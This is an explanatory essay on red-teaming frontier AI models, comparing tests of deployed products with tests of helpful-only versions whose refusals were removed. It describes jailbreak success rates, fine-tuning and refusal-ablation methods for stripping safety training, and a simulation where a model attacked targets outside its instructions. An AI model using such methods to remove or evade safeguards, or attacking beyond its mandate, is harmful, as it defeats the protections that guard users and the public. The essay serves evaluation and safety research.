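# Red Teaming AI Models With Safeguards Removed and As Deployed

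## The layers of protection around a model and the versions testers receive

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its failures before a hostile party does. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" team played the enemy, and computer security adopted it long before anyone applied it to language models. Red teamers try to get dangerous help from an AI model, such as a protocol for growing a pathogen or a working attack on software. They write prompts by hand, run automated attacks, and increasingly give the model tools and hours to work to see how far it gets.

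Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their day, red-team them before release, using both their own staff and outside groups. They can give testers the product as users will receive it, or a version with some or all of its protections removed. Testers attack the product to find out how well its protections hold, and use the less protected version to find out what the model could do for someone who got past them.

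The same evaluation can mean different things depending on which version of the model is tested. Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign. A helpful-only version, whose weights the developer has trained or altered to make it comply with every request, fell well short of the ability needed to run one autonomously. The fully trained model refused. Neither run produced a working campaign, but only the helpful-only run measured the model's skill, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the job.

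### What stands between a user and the model

Refusal training changes the model itself. After a model has learned language and facts from a very large body of text, the developer trains it further until it declines requests for things like help with a nerve agent. A common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the model is trained towards the kind they rate highly. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, so any copy of the weights includes it. Refusals can also vary by user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a refusal boundary that becomes more conservative, and covers more dual-use topics, for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

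The system prompt is a block of instructions that a product's operator places before the user's first message, and it also serves as a layer of protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document published with the models, reports that the safety instructions on claude.ai, the company's chat site, improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both single exchanges and longer conversations. Anthropic had found the same with Opus 5 when it compared the site with the API, the programming interface through which software sends requests directly, with no system prompt. A red team that uses the API without a system prompt is therefore testing the model without one layer of protection, even if no one has deliberately disabled a safeguard.

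Safeguard classifiers are separate models that read the user's input, the main model's output or both, and block or flag what looks dangerous. They miss some dangerous content and block some harmless content. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin in cybersecurity and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless work. A triggered classifier does not always produce a visible refusal. On the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic has a weaker model answer some queries instead, in under 5% of sessions. A tester who does not know this could easily attribute the weaker model's answers to Fable 5 and underestimate its capabilities.

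Monitoring covers a whole session or many sessions, in which any single message might look innocent. OpenAI monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra in which the model operates tools, looking for misaligned behavior by the model itself. Before the launch, OpenAI also described monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorized activity in progress, so monitors and classifiers overlap.

Finally, account enforcement acts on the person using the model. A developer can ban users, require proof of identity, or reserve some abilities for vetted customers. Bans are most useful against an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts, because each failed attempt gives the developer another chance to detect them.

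Some protections cannot be switched off for a tester. Anthropic lists, among its defenses against chemical and biological misuse, a bug bounty (payment to outsiders who report weaknesses), threat intelligence, security against theft of the weights, and rapid response to newly found jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or structuring requests to get past the safeguards. Most of these defenses work over weeks or months, so a two-week red-teaming exercise will barely test them.

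### Four versions of the same model

Testers receive one of roughly four versions of the model. The table shows the typical arrangement for each, but individual tests differ from it, most often in the lower rows.

| Layer | Helpful-only model | Classifiers-off configuration | Production with selected layers disabled | Full production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Absent or trained away, though some refusals may remain | Present | Present | Present |
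| System prompt | None, or the tester's own | None, or the tester's own | Present, unless it is a layer under study | Present |
| Input and output classifiers | Off | Some or all off | On, except any under study | On |
| Monitoring | Usually logging only | Usually logging only | On or off by agreement | On |
| Account enforcement | Suspended for testers | Suspended for testers | Often suspended for testers | On |

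A helpful-only model has different weights from the product. The other versions use the product's weights and differ in the protections around them, so the developer can set them up by changing account settings, without any training. Because the weights are the same, a version with its classifiers turned off still refuses requests, and a tester may learn very little from it about whether the model can design a dangerous experiment.

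Other tests need a model with its refusals intact. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined whether the model would attack targets outside its instructions during a simulated security exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (late September 2026) explains that the institute turned off the model's cyber classifiers, which exist to block such activity, because it wanted to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. The test was meant to measure propensity, which is what a model tends to do unprompted. A helpful-only model would have been a poor subject because its inclinations have been altered.

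Production with selected layers disabled is the deployed product with one or two protections turned off. A team might switch off the input classifier so that its attacks reach the output classifier, or suspend bans so that it can keep testing after many flagged messages. The team learns how the remaining layers perform, but it has to remember that a real attacker would also face the disabled ones.

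### Why "safeguards off" does not identify a version

Even careful published reports blur these distinctions. Anthropic's card covers two configurations with identical weights, Fable 5.1 for the general public and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. According to the summary, Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards" in biology and cybersecurity. But the methods section states that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards" and reflects the model's underlying capabilities, and it describes the helpful-only version in nearly the same terms.

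Those descriptions cannot all be literally true. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests to coding agents about as often as other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic switched to a helpful-only version for part of its biology testing because refusals were lowering the scores. A model with no safeguards would not have caused that problem. Most likely, Mythos 5.1 runs with fewer blocking classifiers but keeps its refusal training, which makes it much closer to a classifiers-off configuration than to a helpful-only model.

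It is also unclear which version of the model produced some of the results. At the start of its chapter on catastrophic risks, Anthropic writes that it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1 (a snapshot is a copy of the model saved at one point in training). Two pages later, it explains that the scores for expert red teaming, trials of how much the model helps people, and automated tests on known biological weapons came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. On one of those automated tests, a long virology task, the model scored 0.81 against a benchmark of 0.80 for notable capability. The accompanying text attributes this score to Claude Mythos 5.1 without specifying the snapshot, which matters when the margin is only 0.01.

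Other developers and testers use labels that are just as loose. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, with their "cyber safeguards disabled". AISI rightly warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. But "safeguards" is a broader term than "classifiers", which AISI used in its September report, so "safeguards disabled" could also describe a model trained to refuse less.

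OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. In this comparison, OpenAI applies the phrase "without production safeguards" only to Sol. If Astra had its safeguards on, the drop would reflect both the change of model and the addition of safeguards.

Even "production" can be ambiguous. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) again presents one underlying model under two names, and organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for the less restricted one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes the looser safeguards to be the only difference. Both products have real customers, so testers of "the deployed model" have to specify which customers it is deployed to. OpenAI's adjustable refusal boundary raises the same question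 within a single product.

### Helpful-only, low-refusal, pre-mitigation

The idea of a helpful-only model came from work on training assistants. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Yuntao Bai and colleagues put much of this into practice in 2022, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness as separate data sets, and found that the two aims conflicted because a model can avoid harm very reliably by being evasive. Separate data sets also allowed them to train a model on the helpfulness data alone. They used this helpful-only model as a comparison in a training experiment, and such models were only later used to measure danger.

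When developers began to publish tests for dangerous capabilities, they used different terms for the model versions they tested. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) surveyed these published tests. For Claude 3 and 3.5, Anthropic tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on what it called a "low-refusal" version, without defining how low. OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1 gave specific figures for both "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" models, and the paper cited it as the precedent to follow. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as run "without guardrails", but the models still refused requests.

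These terms mean different things. "Low-refusal" describes the model's behavior, but it tells a reader little without a refusal rate. "Helpful-only" describes the developer's training goal, which the resulting model may not meet. "Pre-mitigation" implies that the developer saved a copy of the model before adding the protections.

By 2025 "helpful-only" had become the common name for these models. Zhao and Dong (2025) write in *Jinx* that leading AI companies widely use them internally for red teaming and for evaluating alignment. For example, testers can compare a safety-trained model with its helpful-only counterpart. If the two produce similar harmful output, something in the safety training has failed. Zhao and Dong released Jinx, a set of helpful-only variants of popular open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), because researchers outside the companies had no access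 to the internal ones.

### Why the "before" model may not exist

The term "pre-mitigation" fits a simple training sequence. A developer would train the model on text, train it to be helpful, save a copy, and then train it to refuse certain requests. The saved copy would be the pre-mitigation model, with the final model's full capabilities but without its refusals.

Most modern models may never have had a version with full skills and no training to refuse. Bowen and colleagues point out that developers may train a model for several objectives at once, including refusal. Suppose each round of training mixes coding problems, ordinary questions and harmful requests, and rewards both good code and well-judged refusals. A copy saved early refuses little but also writes worse code, while a copy saved late has the full coding skill but has the refusals in the same weights.

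Testing the model from before this further training does not help much. That model continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions or work through long tasks with tools, so its scores would understate what the finished model can do. Safety work may also have shaped it already. OpenAI reports that the alignment improvements in GPT-6 Astra range from the composition of the pretraining data, the text a model first learns from, to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning.

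So the developer has to make a helpful-only model deliberately, for instance by training a finished model to stop refusing. The result is a substitute that may still refuse some requests or may have lost some capability. Bowen and colleagues set a demanding standard for a pre-mitigation model, that it refuse nothing and be at least as capable as the version with mitigations outside controversial subjects. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 falls short of the first requirement, since Anthropic saw it occasionally refuse harmful or dual-use biology tasks or underperform on them. Anthropic does not think this significantly affects its conclusions, but it does make "does not include any safeguards" too strong a description.

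Outside testers have often had little say in which version of a model they receive. When Bowen and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2025, independent evaluators such as AISI and METR, a nonprofit that measures how much models can do autonomously, had mainly tested post-mitigation models through an API, possibly because they could get nothing else. Access has since widened. Anthropic now engages external evaluators to test iterations of a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and AISI has run OpenAI's models with classifiers off. A request for "the model with safeguards off" is too vague, so testers who have a choice should specify the snapshot, whether its weights keep their refusal training, which classifiers stay on, what system prompt is used, and what happens to the account when the monitoring flags it.

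## Choosing which version to test

Testers should choose the version that puts them in about the same position as the attacker they are worried about. That position depends on how the attacker would get past the safeguards and what access they would have afterwards. Someone who coaxes a dangerous answer out of the public product still sends every message through the developer's servers, where classifiers and monitors check it. An attacker with a copy of the weights faces no classifiers and can retrain the model as much as they like.

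### Ways past the safeguards

Anyone with an ordinary account can try to jailbreak a model. Testers can attack the production configuration to learn how hard jailbreaks are to find. To learn what an attacker would gain from a successful one, they can send the same requests to a helpful-only model, which answers roughly as the product would if the jailbreak had worked completely. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 as an "upper-bound proxy" for what an attacker might get by jailbreaking o3, or by breaking a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces and requesting them separately.

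Fine-tuning access gives an attacker more options. Some developers let customers train a model further on their own examples while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Bowen and colleagues report that attackers can easily get around the moderation on such services, and that in early 2025 Google let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models with no restrictions on the training data. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the Chinese organizations Concordia AI and Z.AI, point out that even training on common, harmless data sets can accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

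A helpful-only model is a fair stand-in for a model fine-tuned through a commercial service. If customers can choose their own training data, testers should also train the helpful-only model further in the dangerous subject, since an attacker could. They should also attack the service itself, because its provider can still monitor customers and revoke their access. For that reason, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an AI company that runs its own fine-tuning service, places the risk of such services between that of ordinary API access and that of published weights.

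A thief who copies the weights doesn't get the classifiers, the monitoring or the account bans. At first, the stolen model still refuses harmful requests, which matches the classifiers-off configuration. The refusals won't last, because training on a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo safety training, as Tse and colleagues note. The helpful-only model is therefore the better stand-in here too, with extra training in the dangerous subject if the likely thief is well funded.

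An insider may not need to steal or retrain a model, because developers keep several versions for research. Bowen and colleagues consider companies that retain unmitigated weights especially vulnerable to both their own staff and intruders. The helpful-only model that testers evaluate may be the same copy that someone would misuse.

Developers also loosen safeguards on purpose. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) described GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted security teams, many of whom had been getting refusals from frontier models. An attacker who gets through the vetting, or takes over a vetted user's account, faces only the permissive version's safeguards, so testers have to attack that version separately.

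When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model. Testers have to assume that some people will retrain it for harm, so the version to test is one that the developer has deliberately retrained in the same way.

In most of these cases the attacker ends up with a model that no longer refuses. That is the main reason for developers to give outside evaluators a helpful-only model, and lack of time is another. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that guardrails on a deployed product can hide the model's full capabilities, and that rate limits may keep an evaluator from running enough trials for a statistically meaningful result. They also note that the outside evaluators AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If evaluators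 spend most of such a week looking for jailbreaks, their results reflect both their own skill at jailbreaking and the model's skill at biology, and they can't tell how much each contributed. With a helpful-only model, they can spend the week testing the model's skill at biology.

### Lower bounds, and why neither test gives a ceiling

Let *A* be the most the model could do for a determined attacker with no safeguards in the way, and *a* what testers got out of a helpful-only version. The testers may have missed a better prompt, a useful tool or a round of extra training, so *a* ≤ *A*. Let *E* be the most that any attacker could extract from the deployed product, and *e* the most that the red team extracted. Better attacks may exist, so *e* ≤ *E*. The developer wants to know *E*, and possibly *A*, but has only *a* and *e*.

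Both tests tend to underestimate risk, so finding a problem is much stronger evidence than failing to find one. If a helpful-only model reliably completes a dangerous task, it has the capability. If it fails, the testers have learned only that they couldn't get it to succeed with the tools and time they had. Similarly, a working jailbreak proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, but a team that finds none in two weeks may have missed one.

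The gap between *e* and *E* can be very large. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. A red team that tested only direct requests would have reported that the safeguards were nearly perfect, but under a single, simple jailbreak the model complied with up to 99.4% of requests.

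If the guarded and unguarded versions have the same underlying skill and the same tools, then *E* ≤ *A*, because safeguards can only take ability away. But *E*, what someone can get out of the guarded product, may still exceed *a*, what testers got out of the unguarded one, because the testers may have fallen well short of *A*.

The tools may also differ, and then even *E* ≤ *A* can fail. A product might have web search or a code interpreter that the test version lacked, or it might spend longer on each problem. When Wallace and colleagues retrained a model to be as dangerous as possible in biology, most of the improvement came from removing its refusals and giving it a web browser. If they had tested a helpful-only model without the browser, someone who jailbroke a product with one might have beaten their score. Retraining can also make the helpful-only version less skilled, and developers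 sometimes keep improving the product after giving testers a snapshot.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much a test can miss when it only varies the input. They applied eight "unlearning" methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, to try to train away its knowledge of hazardous biology. They then tried to recover that knowledge with eleven attacks, five that acted through the model's input and six that tampered with its weights or internal activity.

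The original model scored 0.70 on a multiple-choice test of the hazardous material. The unlearning method with the best trade-off between removing knowledge and preserving the model's other abilities lowered the score to 0.26, about what guessing would give. The best input attack raised it only to 0.28, but the best tampering attack raised it to 0.66. A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, even though most of it was still in the model.

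In these experiments, fine-tuning attacks generally outperformed the best input attacks, so Che and colleagues propose using them as a conservative estimate of what an unknown future prompt might achieve. That seems reasonable as a rule of thumb, though the evidence comes from one small model and uses known attacks as stand-ins for unknown ones. The order was also reversed on the original Llama, with nothing unlearned, where the best input attack reached 0.75 and the best tampering attack only 0.71. The difference is small and may be noise, but a true upper bound could not be lower than the input attack's score. Tse and colleagues write that tampering tests provide "tighter upper bounds" on what attackers could extract. Strictly speaking, the tests provide higher lower bounds, which is still a good reason to run them.

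Critics of capability testing in general cite the same uncertainty, arguing that a low score offers little reassurance if unknown methods could always draw out more. Bowen and colleagues accept the premise but answer that policymakers should treat the scores as lower bounds and leave a safety margin. They do not say how wide the margin should be. A lower bound alone cannot determine that, so the width has to come from a judgment about how much harder and longer a real attacker would try than the testers did.

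### Four scenarios and a chemistry test

Bowen and colleagues combine the two kinds of test into a grid, where each combination of results implies a different action. One axis is whether the model has dangerous abilities without safeguards, and the other is whether the safeguarded product refuses dangerous requests.

| | Product reliably refuses | Product often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe to offer through an API or as published weights | May be safe to deploy, but the developer should strengthen its safeguards before releasing a more capable model |
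| Dangerous ability found | May be safe through an API with suitable restrictions. Keep the weights secret and protect them from theft. Offer fine-tuning only once safeguards are highly reliable | No deployment of any kind until the safeguards are much stronger |

Whether to publish weights depends almost entirely on the row (how dangerous the model is without safeguards), since anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals. Whether to release it through an API depends on both the row and the column (how well the safeguards work). The least obvious cell is the top right, where a harmless model has poor safeguards. In the grid, this result counts as a useful warning about the developer's next model.

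The rows only apply if someone has drawn a line between dangerous and not dangerous, which safety frameworks call a capability threshold. In a small case study from early 2025, Bowen and colleagues showed how much depends on that line. They tested four models that are now only of historical interest: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Companies keep helpful-only versions of their models private, so none was available for the four models tested. The substitute was a set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP-Chem, a public test. The questions cover knowledge that could contribute to dangerous work, but they look harmless enough that models almost never refuse them, so even a fully safeguarded model reveals at least some of what it knows. o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored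 45%.

To measure refusals, they had GPT-4o rewrite the multiple-choice questions as open-ended requests that a would-be weapon maker might send. An automated filter kept the 39 requests it flagged as unsafe, and another model graded the answers. GPT-4o complied with 50% of the requests, and the other three models complied with 10–15%.

If accuracy above 60% on the chemistry questions is unacceptable, then GPT-4o has dangerous knowledge and weak refusals, and OpenAI should not deploy it in any form until it has better safeguards. OpenAI's o1 has similar knowledge but mostly refuses, so it could be released through an API if OpenAI protected the weights. The Claude and Gemini models might be safe even with their weights published. If the limit is 80% instead, the same results make all four models acceptable, and GPT-4o's willingness to help becomes a problem to fix before the next model rather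 than a reason to stop its release. In a later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) add a 20% limit on compliance and acknowledge that the 60% and 20% figures are arbitrary.

The study is useful as a demonstration of the method, but its results support little beyond that. With only 39 questions, each one moves the compliance rate by more than two and a half percentage points. If a model complied with six of them, about 15%, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 7% to 30%, so we couldn't be confident that its true rate was below the arbitrary 20% limit. GPT-4o also wrote the requests, which may have affected how readily it answered them. A multiple-choice score shows that a model can recognize a right answer, not that it can guide someone through a synthesis.

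Some evidence supports testing the safeguarded version in place of one without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned open-weight Llama 3 models to comply with harmful requests, and found that their multiple-choice accuracy held steady while refusals fell sharply. The safeguarded version's scores were therefore a fair measure of those models' chemistry knowledge, at least on multiple-choice questions.

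A bigger weakness is that the case study tested the product only with direct requests, not jailbreaks. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of these requests, which would put it firmly in the left-hand column of the grid, but under attack it would move to the right. Bowen and colleagues separately recommend testing how well safeguards withstand attack. The result of that test should determine a model's column in the grid.

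### Can one version be enough?

Some people would skip one of the two tests because a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use, needs only one line of argument that works. If the model cannot do anything dangerous even without safeguards (an inability argument), how well it refuses doesn't matter. It may also seem unnecessary to test what the model can do without safeguards if the product reliably refuses.

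Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations should inform a developer's strategy as well as its safety case. Refusal rates on a harmless model show whether the safeguards are likely to work on a dangerous one. Capability scores on a model that refuses well show how much harm it could do if the refusals failed.

This reply concedes that a sound inability argument justifies releasing the model, and claims only that the developer would learn something useful from further testing. That is probably correct. If a helpful-only model with good tools and serious elicitation falls far short of danger, the developer will learn little about this release from testing its refusals. The test is still worth running, because it's better to find out that the safeguards don't work while nothing depends on them. But since it mainly prepares for later models, a developer short of time could reasonably postpone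 it.

Testing only the deployed product is much harder to defend. It gives the developer a lower bound on what attackers can extract, but no estimate of what better attacks would extract. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, a single attack made the difference between 0.3% and 99.4%. Without a capability test, nobody would know how much harm such a failure could cause.

An inability argument weakens over time as people find better ways to prompt a released model and developers connect it to new tools. The developer of a hosted model can test it again and add safeguards if the argument no longer holds. The argument also covers only misuse. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that capability scores may reveal little about a model that deceives its developers.

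Another objection is that the helpful-only model is itself a hazard, because to measure the danger, the developer removes the model's protections and then gives outsiders access to it. Bowen and colleagues briefly recommend good security and restricted access. Charnock and colleagues explain in more detail that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help plan a cyberattack, and that honest evaluators' findings about dangerous abilities or weak classifiers could help attackers if they leaked. Charnock and colleagues think this is unlikely, and suggest letting evaluators work through an API so that the weights never leave the developer, with temporary accounts that expire automatically and logs of who did what.

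In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) worry more about access in general. They list seven kinds of security risk, including model theft, stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended. The main difficulty they see is that deeper access improves tests but also increases exposure to these risks.

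How much danger a helpful-only copy adds depends on who gets hold of it. A capable thief who takes the ordinary weights can remove the refusals without much trouble, so finding a helpful-only copy next to them saves only a little work. The copy adds much more danger if someone steals an evaluator's password, because that person can't retrain the model and would otherwise face its refusals. This risk is a good reason to limit who can log in and to delete the copy after testing. It is a weak reason not to make the copy at all, because the developer would then have to guess how dangerous its ordinary weights are and how much protection they need.

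### When anyone can remove the safeguards

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no longer a single production configuration to defend. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on terrorist misuse, points out that a developer can restrict or withdraw a hosted model but can never recall a file people have downloaded. Classifiers released with the weights protect only users who choose to run them.

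Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse such a model into four groups by skill and resources, from ordinary users who modify nothing to organizations with expertise and computing power comparable to a developer's. The groups can help one another, even unintentionally. For example, a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and republish it for ordinary users to download. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, thousands of versions of open-weight models with their safeguards removed are available on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

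Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do through further training. They allow a closed model to be judged as its provider deploys it, with refusals and monitoring in place. This standard is too lenient for closed models because fine-tuning services can override a hosted model's guardrails, as Tse and colleagues note, and a closed model's weights can be stolen.

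OpenAI had used the worst-case approach in August 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models. Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, pointed out that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated harm by checking how often the released model refused unsafe prompts, although determined attackers would modify it. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but couldn't have built such a model from scratch. They played this attacker themselves by retraining the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with OpenAI's own methods.

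Researchers at OpenAI made one version that simply complied with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. They then trained further versions for maximum skill, one in biology with a web browser and specialist material, and another in cybersecurity on competition-style hacking puzzles. They compared these with o3 and three leading open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. They needed a helpful-only version of o3 for biology, but the ordinary version was good enough for cybersecurity because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

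In biology, the choice of version made a large difference. The released gpt-oss scored zero on long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human expert baseline. But even the retrained version did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and lower on the rest. On four tests run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models in biology, by small margins.

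Retraining achieved very little in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser hardly helped either, because the model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, every model failed completely unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional puzzles would take 367 tries. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network could not.

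OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat. OpenAI released the ordinary weights but not the retrained versions.

When OpenAI released the models, Eric Wallace described the aim as a rough "upper bound" on the harm attackers could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The paper lists several reasons the team may have fallen short of the model's maximum. The team used a fairly small set of training material and simple tools, and it did not try to put back the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Someone with more patience might get further, though they would need considerable resources.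 The result is still a far better estimate of the potential harm than a refusal rate.

The comparison with other models is harder to interpret. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know the marginal risk, meaning how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already get. They did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so those models' worst-case scores are too low and the comparison overstates the risk gpt-oss adds, which is an error on the cautious side. Using a helpful-only o3 as the closed-model baseline understates the added risk if o3's real safeguards were hard to beat, because most attackers could not get what the helpful-only version gave the researchers.

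The same problem arose in July 2026 with *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British institute and its American counterpart of a model whose weights Moonshot AI was about to publish. TechInformed reports that the agencies tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards disabled, although the public versions have them on. Kimi K3 executed arbitrary code in none of 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. Disabling the safeguards is right for comparing what the models can do. To estimate how much publishing Kimi K3 would add to what attackers can already do, one would also want to test the closed models with their safeguards on.

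Wallace and colleagues themselves raise a further drawback of marginal risk. If every developer compares its new model only with the last one published, a series of small steps can lead to a very dangerous model without any single release looking like a large change. The baseline can change quickly. In August 2025, they judged the best models to be well below expert hackers. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network.

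In 2026, Thinking Machines followed the general approach of the gpt-oss study before publishing the weights of its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It trained variants of both to comply with harmful requests, reasoning that refusals would give no lasting protection once the weights were public. The variants gave no new help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks beyond what existing open-weight models provide. The company describes this as a test of worst-case capabilities, but it does not mention the additional training in dangerous subjects that OpenAI carried out. Training for compliance alone is a weaker test of what a well-funded attacker could do. The finding also covers only marginal risk, and Thinking Machines says its approach will have to change as its models come closer to the frontier.

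Developers can also release a model in stages, which delays the point at which only the worst-case test matters. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first gave its model GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then offered it more widely and through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. During the API stage, tests of the production configuration are still useful because the developer can fix any problems they uncover. The worst-case test has to be finished before the weights are published, because the developer can't withdraw them afterward.

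## Making a helpful-only model and checking that it is a fair substitute

A helpful-only model is a fair substitute if it matches the released model in everything except its refusals. The match is never exact, and how close it is depends partly on how the developer made the helpful-only model.

### How developers make one

One way to make a helpful-only model is to never teach it to refuse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-4o. The company filtered safety-related questions and refusals out of the examples that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and then rewarded the model for answering every query. Because the helpful-only model is trained separately rather than modified from the released one, the two can differ in ways unrelated to refusals.

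A model may refuse requests even if it has had no safety training. OpenAI trained a helpful-only o3-mini without safety data, and it still refused in some subjects, though it was often easier to jailbreak there than the ordinary o3-mini. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 study from the AI safety research programs MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, found similar behavior in open models. The researchers took models trained only to predict text and taught them to follow instructions using nothing but harmless math conversations. Some of these models then often refused harmful requests. The refusals most likely come from the original training text, which now contains many examples of AI assistants declining to help.

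More often, the developer starts from a finished model and trains it to comply. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. A cheaper method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate written examples of compliant answers. The model may also pick up other traits the examples share, such as brevity or eagerness.

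Refusal ablation, which hobbyists call "abliteration", involves no training. Researchers compare a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gives a direction in the space of possible internal states, and in many chat models this direction strongly affects whether the model refuses. The researchers then edit the weights so that the model can no longer use that direction.

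Character training is the most ambitious method. The developer writes a description of an assistant that helps with every request, explaining how it behaves and why, and trains the model to be that assistant. The developer hopes that a model with a consistent character will comply in situations its training examples didn't cover.

### What removing refusals does to knowledge and writing

The most systematic comparison of fine-tuning and refusal ablation comes from the research organization FAR.AI. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) released software that removes a model's refusals and tests the model before and after. They tried it on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

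They measured knowledge with the nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions of WMDP, whose chemistry portion Bowen and colleagues had used in their earlier case study. The software reads off which of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability, so it gets an answer even from a model that would refuse in writing. To measure compliance, they used 1,111 open-ended requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and had an automated grader decide whether each reply complied. They also had another AI model rate the quality of the answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

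The table gives some of the results for biology. The fine-tuned versions are the ones that learned from 51 harmful requests with compliant answers.

| Model | Version | Compliance | Accuracy | Compliance × accuracy | Quality on trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 93% |
| | Fine-tuned | 73% | 73% | 0.53 | 70% |
| | Refusal-edited | 98% | 74% | 0.73 | 92% |
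| Llama 3.3 70B | Original | 18% | 82% | 0.15 | 97% |
| | Fine-tuned | 78% | 82% | 0.64 | 84% |
| | Refusal-edited | 99% | 82% | 0.81 | 98% |
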